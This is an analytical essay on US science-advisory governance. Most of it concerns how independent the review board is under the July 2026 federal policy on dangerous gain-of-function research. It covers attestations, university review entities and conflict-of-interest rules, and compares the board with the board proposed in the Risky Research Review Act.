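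The appeal could also make it easier to remove experts without a formal rule. Woodward and Zorn distinguish Kennedy's appointments from the EPA's ban by pointing out that the EPA put its policy in a single written directive, which courts could review. Kennedy made a series of individual choices and published no policy. If the appeal court accepts this distinction, officials who want to replace a panel would be legally safer if they never wrote down their reasons.

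### A different lean

The new vaccine panel was less favourable to vaccines than its predecessor, at least in the three votes that the medical groups challenged. It still recommended annual flu vaccination in June 2025, and three members opposed the change on hepatitis B. But Levi, who led the panel's working group on Covid vaccines, had co-written studies of their possible harms.

Kennedy wanted fewer recommended vaccines and picked the members himself, so the votes may reflect his views more than the value of vaccine experience. He might have found vaccine researchers who were just as sceptical, or cardiologists who favoured vaccines. The votes therefore do not show that outsiders are naturally stricter than practitioners.

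Treating both sides' ties alike would not guarantee balance either. If the EPA had barred industry employees as well as grant holders, the imaginary board of 20 would have kept seven academics and no industry scientists. Companies would have had as much reason to complain about that board as academics had about the real one.

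## How independent is the new US review board for pathogen research?

The review board in the July 2026 policy is more independent of the scientists who propose experiments than of the agencies that pay for them. Funding agencies set up the board, receive its advice and make the final decision. The scientists and their universities write the main document it relies on. By early December 2026, nearly seven weeks after the board was due, there was no public sign of its members or charter.

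*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is dated 20 July. Cobb (2026) reports in *Washington Update*, a newsletter from a federation of biology societies, that the White House released it on 28 July. The policy bans funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research and for research involving foreign countries, institutions or people that the government considers a concern.

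An experiment counts as dangerous only if it meets two conditions. First, it must aim at one of the seven listed outcomes, achieve one, or have a substantial risk of doing so. Second, it must be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals. The second condition is important because it can exclude experiments that meet the first. Laboratories often adapt viruses to grow in mice, for example, which changes the range of hosts a virus can infect but may pose little danger to anyone.

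The independent third-party review body (ITPRB) checks borderline work against both conditions. Purely computational research, including software that designs new biological agents, is exempt unless it involves a foreign entity of concern.

### One proposal, step by step

Suppose a university virologist wants NIH funding to study why a bat virus infects only some species, and plans to alter one of the virus's proteins.

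1. Before applying, she decides whether the work is dangerous gain-of-function research or might be, and attests to her answer in writing. If she thinks it might be, she and her university's review entity, a committee that the policy requires, write an initial risk-benefit analysis.
2. A university official certifies the application under penalty of law, and the university attests that her answer is correct.
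3. NIH checks the answer and can disagree with it. If NIH is considering funding the project, it asks the virologist and the review entity for a full risk-benefit assessment and a plan for reducing the risks.
4. The ITPRB studies these documents and makes a recommendation, within 90 days if practicable.
5. NIH decides whether to fund the work.

NIH could reject a project that the board had cleared. It could not easily fund one that the board considered dangerous, because doing so would presumably break the ban. But the policy does not specify who ultimately decides whether an experiment meets the definition.

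The board relies on other people to identify the proposals it should review. Suppose it should review 40 proposals a year, investigators and universities flag 32, and agency staff catch four of the other eight. The board may audit up to 25% of negative attestations each year, so on average it would find at most one of the remaining four, and at least three would go ahead without review.

Auditing a quarter of all negative attestations could be impractical. If investigators filed 20,000 a year, a quarter would be 5,000, or about 20 every working day. The policy is also unclear about whether agencies must send the board every negative attestation or only those for proposals the agencies have flagged.

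Penalties may do more than audits to make investigators careful. A researcher or university that makes a false attestation can lose its current federal funding and up to five years of future life sciences funding. Grant terms must also make compliance material to payment under the False Claims Act, which lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. A laboratory technician who knew an attestation was false might therefore have a financial reason to report it. An investigator who is unsure may prefer to flag the project or drop it.

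Penalties do not help when an investigator honestly underestimates the danger. Under the policy, research "has the potential" for an outcome if people with relevant scientific expertise would expect that outcome with "non-trivial likelihood". The policy excludes outcomes that they would consider possible but highly unlikely. The people with the most relevant expertise often do similar experiments themselves, so their shared assumptions can affect whether anyone outside the university sees the proposal.

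### The university's review entity

The review entity must have at least five members with enough life-science expertise to judge the research. The policy encourages universities to add local residents and members of their biosafety committees, but does not require either. Members cannot have a conflict of interest with the research under review, but they can be the investigator's colleagues, and their employer will usually receive the grant.

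Institutional biosafety committees, which approve the safety precautions for genetic engineering experiments, have stricter membership rules. NIH's guidelines require at least five members, including at least two who represent the surrounding community and have no other connection with the institution. They also bar members from reviewing projects they work on or have a direct financial interest in. Two outsiders make up 40% of a committee of five but only 13% of a committee of 15, so they seldom control the result, but they can ask questions that colleagues might avoid.

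Universities do not always include outsiders when the rules make them optional. The *Institutional Review Entity Charter* (2026) of UNT Health, a Texas university, makes the review entity a subset of the biosafety committee and leaves out the community members. UNT approved the charter in January, under the earlier federal rules. One possible reason for the exclusion is that some proposals contain sensitive information, although the new policy suggests non-disclosure agreements for that problem. According to Columbia University's *IBRAC Charge*, a university executive sets up the review entity there as an ad hoc committee.

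The virologist plans to engineer a virus, so her project would probably also go to a biosafety committee, where community members could question the laboratory's precautions. But the ITPRB receives the risk-benefit assessment from the review entity, which may include no outsiders.

NIH is also rewriting the rules for biosafety committees. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), published in August, describes a plan to strengthen the committees and widen their work from genetic engineering to biohazards in general. Under the draft, institutions would stop sending NIH an annual list of members but would have to keep a current one on their websites. That would make it easier to check who the outsiders are. The policy on dangerous research, by contrast, does not require universities to publish who sits on their review entities.

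### Who writes the assessment?

The policy requires the review entity to produce the assessment "in conjunction with" the investigator, who therefore helps write the document the board will use to judge her own experiment. This gives her a larger role than companies have under the NTSB's party system, which keeps them out of the analysis.

Involving the researcher in the risk-benefit assessment is practical because nobody else knows her planned experiment as well. A good assessment depends on details such as which strain she will use and what she will do if it changes unexpectedly. But the assessment also requires judging how likely an accident is and how valuable the results would be. Those judgements could be biased, because she has a grant at stake and the review entity's members may share her training.

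The ITPRB can ask for more information, but the review entity and the investigator supply that too. Intelligence, defence and law enforcement agencies must have a chance to contribute what they know, which could help the board judge the risk of deliberate misuse. They are less likely to know whether the laboratory has exaggerated the benefits or whether a safer experiment would answer the same question. The policy gives the board no money to commission its own analysis, although the government hired Gryphon Scientific to provide one for the review of 2014 to 2016.

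A board with good members could still learn a lot from a biased assessment. It could ask for the evidence behind each estimate, compare similar proposals from different universities, and notice which ones left out an obvious danger. Over several years, it could find out which review entities were careless. This work would take staff, which the policy does not mention.

### Who may sit on the board?

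The ITPRB will consist of "officials and subject matter experts" from 13 listed fields and any others that the board considers relevant. The list includes microbiology, molecular biology, biosafety, cybersecurity, ethics, clinical medicine and law enforcement. The policy does not fix the number of members or reserve seats for any field. If each field had one seat, practitioners in the narrow sense, meaning people from microbiology, molecular biology and the development of drugs and vaccines, would hold three of the 13. But the agencies could also appoint mostly microbiologists, or nobody who has ever worked with a dangerous virus.

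The word "officials" could include employees of the funding agencies. If every member were a full-time or permanent part-time federal employee, the board would be exempt from the Federal Advisory Committee Act and its fair-balance requirement. The policy leaves the choice of chair, the length of terms and the grounds for removing a member to later documents.

The board must provide its members' names and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest. This could improve on the health department's earlier review committee, whose members were anonymous, although the policy does not specify whether the public will see the names. The board must also publish an annual report on its recommendations, with sensitive information left out.

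The policy does not define a conflict of interest, and the definition used could decide whether any virologist can serve. Under the criminal law on financial conflicts, a virologist employed by one university could usually review a proposal from another. Under the Institute of Medicine's broader definition, which includes related government grants, most academics who do such experiments would be ineligible. The rule for the review entities refers to conflicts "with research under their review", which suggests that members can recuse themselves from particular projects. The rule for the ITPRB lacks that qualification and does not mention recusal, so read literally, it would exclude anyone with any conflict.

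The board's charter could settle how independent it is, but the board will write that charter itself and have considerable discretion in doing so. The policy requires the funding agencies to establish the board, and the Executive Office of the President must approve all the agencies' implementation plans. This spreads control beyond NIH, which ran the NSABB, but gives more of it to the White House.

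An agency head can also request an expedited review, which the board must complete within 30 days, if the work is critical to national security or necessary for responding to a declared emergency. The work's potential benefits must also exceed its potential risks. The agency therefore has to assess much of what the board is supposed to examine before the board does.

### Has anyone appointed the board?

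The agencies had 90 days, until 18 October 2026, to establish the ITPRB. They had until 17 November to issue guidance to research institutions, which have until mid-January 2027 to set up their review entities. No announcement of the board, its members or its charter had turned up by 4 December. The agencies may have established the board without publicity or missed the deadline.

In June 2025 NIH ordered the suspension of projects that met the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research and refused to consider exceptions. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps flagged projects paused until both the guidance and the review system are in place. A delay in creating the board therefore has the same effect on these projects as a restrictive finding, although no panel has reviewed them. An administration that opposed the research could prolong the pause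 by not appointing anyone to the board.

### The board that Congress might create

The U.S. Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* (2025) would create an independent agency called the Life Sciences Research Security Board. Senators Rand Paul, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, introduced the bill in March 2025. The table compares the proposed board with the ITPRB.

| | ITPRB | Board in the Risky Research Review Act |
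|---|---|---|
| Who sets it up | Federal funding agencies | The president appoints members after considering names from congressional committee leaders |
| Members | Officials and experts from 13 or more fields, number not specified | Nine: six life scientists, including the director, two national security experts and one biosafety expert |
| Federal employees | Allowed | Barred, as is anyone who was one in the previous three years |
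| People who do high-risk research | Allowed if they have no "conflicts of interest" | Director barred if he or she took part with federal funding in the previous three years; others must disclose it |
| Removal of members | Not specified | Only for reasons such as neglect of duty or a conflict of interest |
| Staff | Not specified | Up to 25, none of whom may take part in federally funded research |
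| Power | Recommends | Decides whether an agency may fund the work, and sets minimum safety measures |

The bill would make the board much more independent of the funders. It would bar agency employees from trying to influence the board's decisions about research that their agency funds. The board could also demand an agency's records and review proposals that the agency had not classed as high-risk.

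The board's independence from life scientists is less certain, since they would hold six of the nine seats. Even if two of them recused themselves, the remaining four would outnumber the other three members. These scientists need not work on enhancing pathogens, and the bill treats taking part in high-risk research as a potential conflict of interest, which the head of the Office of Government Ethics must examine. If that official finds an actual conflict, the board must manage it, by recusal or removal if necessary. The bill also allows no more than four members who are current or former employees or subcontractors of certain agencies, including the NIH institute that funds much infectious disease research. It does not mention that institute's grant holders.

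The version that a Senate committee approved in 2024 did not become law, and the new bill went to the same committee in 2025. The House's *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), which has the same seats and exclusions, went to two House committees. The July 2026 policy sets up a different body and calls for further legislation, which suggests that neither bill had become law by then. Bills that have not passed will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* lists independent federal review among the options for Congress, along with an outright ban on federal funding, limits on where the research may take place and support for safer alternatives.

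### Microbiologists and their critics

Microbiologists have objected mainly to how much the policy bans. The American Society for Microbiology said the policy's broad categories "will impede our ability as a nation to address infectious disease threats", according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, welcomed the effort to hold other countries to American standards, but wanted the government to invest in safer facilities and training at home instead of prohibiting research. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports that infectious disease and biosafety experts have similar worries about preparing for outbreaks.

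If the definition is too broad, the ITPRB's membership matters even more, because its members will have to separate the dangerous experiments from the many that only resemble them. That is a good reason to include a virologist, but the policy's list of fields does not specifically mention virology.

NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, defended the policy in The Wall Street Journal. He wrote that some research is too risky to pursue and that researchers, institutions and funders would all be accountable for reporting risks, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). But under the policy the funders answer mainly to the White House, which receives their annual reports and can audit their records.

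Some supporters of tighter rules want more independence than this. In a New York Times essay in August, molecular biologist Alina Chan called for a binding standard "set and enforced by someone other than the researchers doing the work" or the agencies funding it. *New York Times Publishes Op-Ed Calling for Stronger Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research*, an article in the anti-vaccine group's news site, The Defender, also quotes Becky McClain, a molecular biologist who fought Pfizer in court for information about a laboratory accident. She thought Chan had overlooked how institutions sacrifice safety to protect themselves from liability. If McClain is right, a university's review entity is poorly suited to starting an assessment.

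Chan was particularly concerned about privately funded and foreign research. Universities that take federal money for life sciences must report their privately funded gain-of-function work each year, but the policy only encourages laboratories without federal money to review theirs. The Risky Research Review Act would leave the same gap, because its board would rule only on federal funding.
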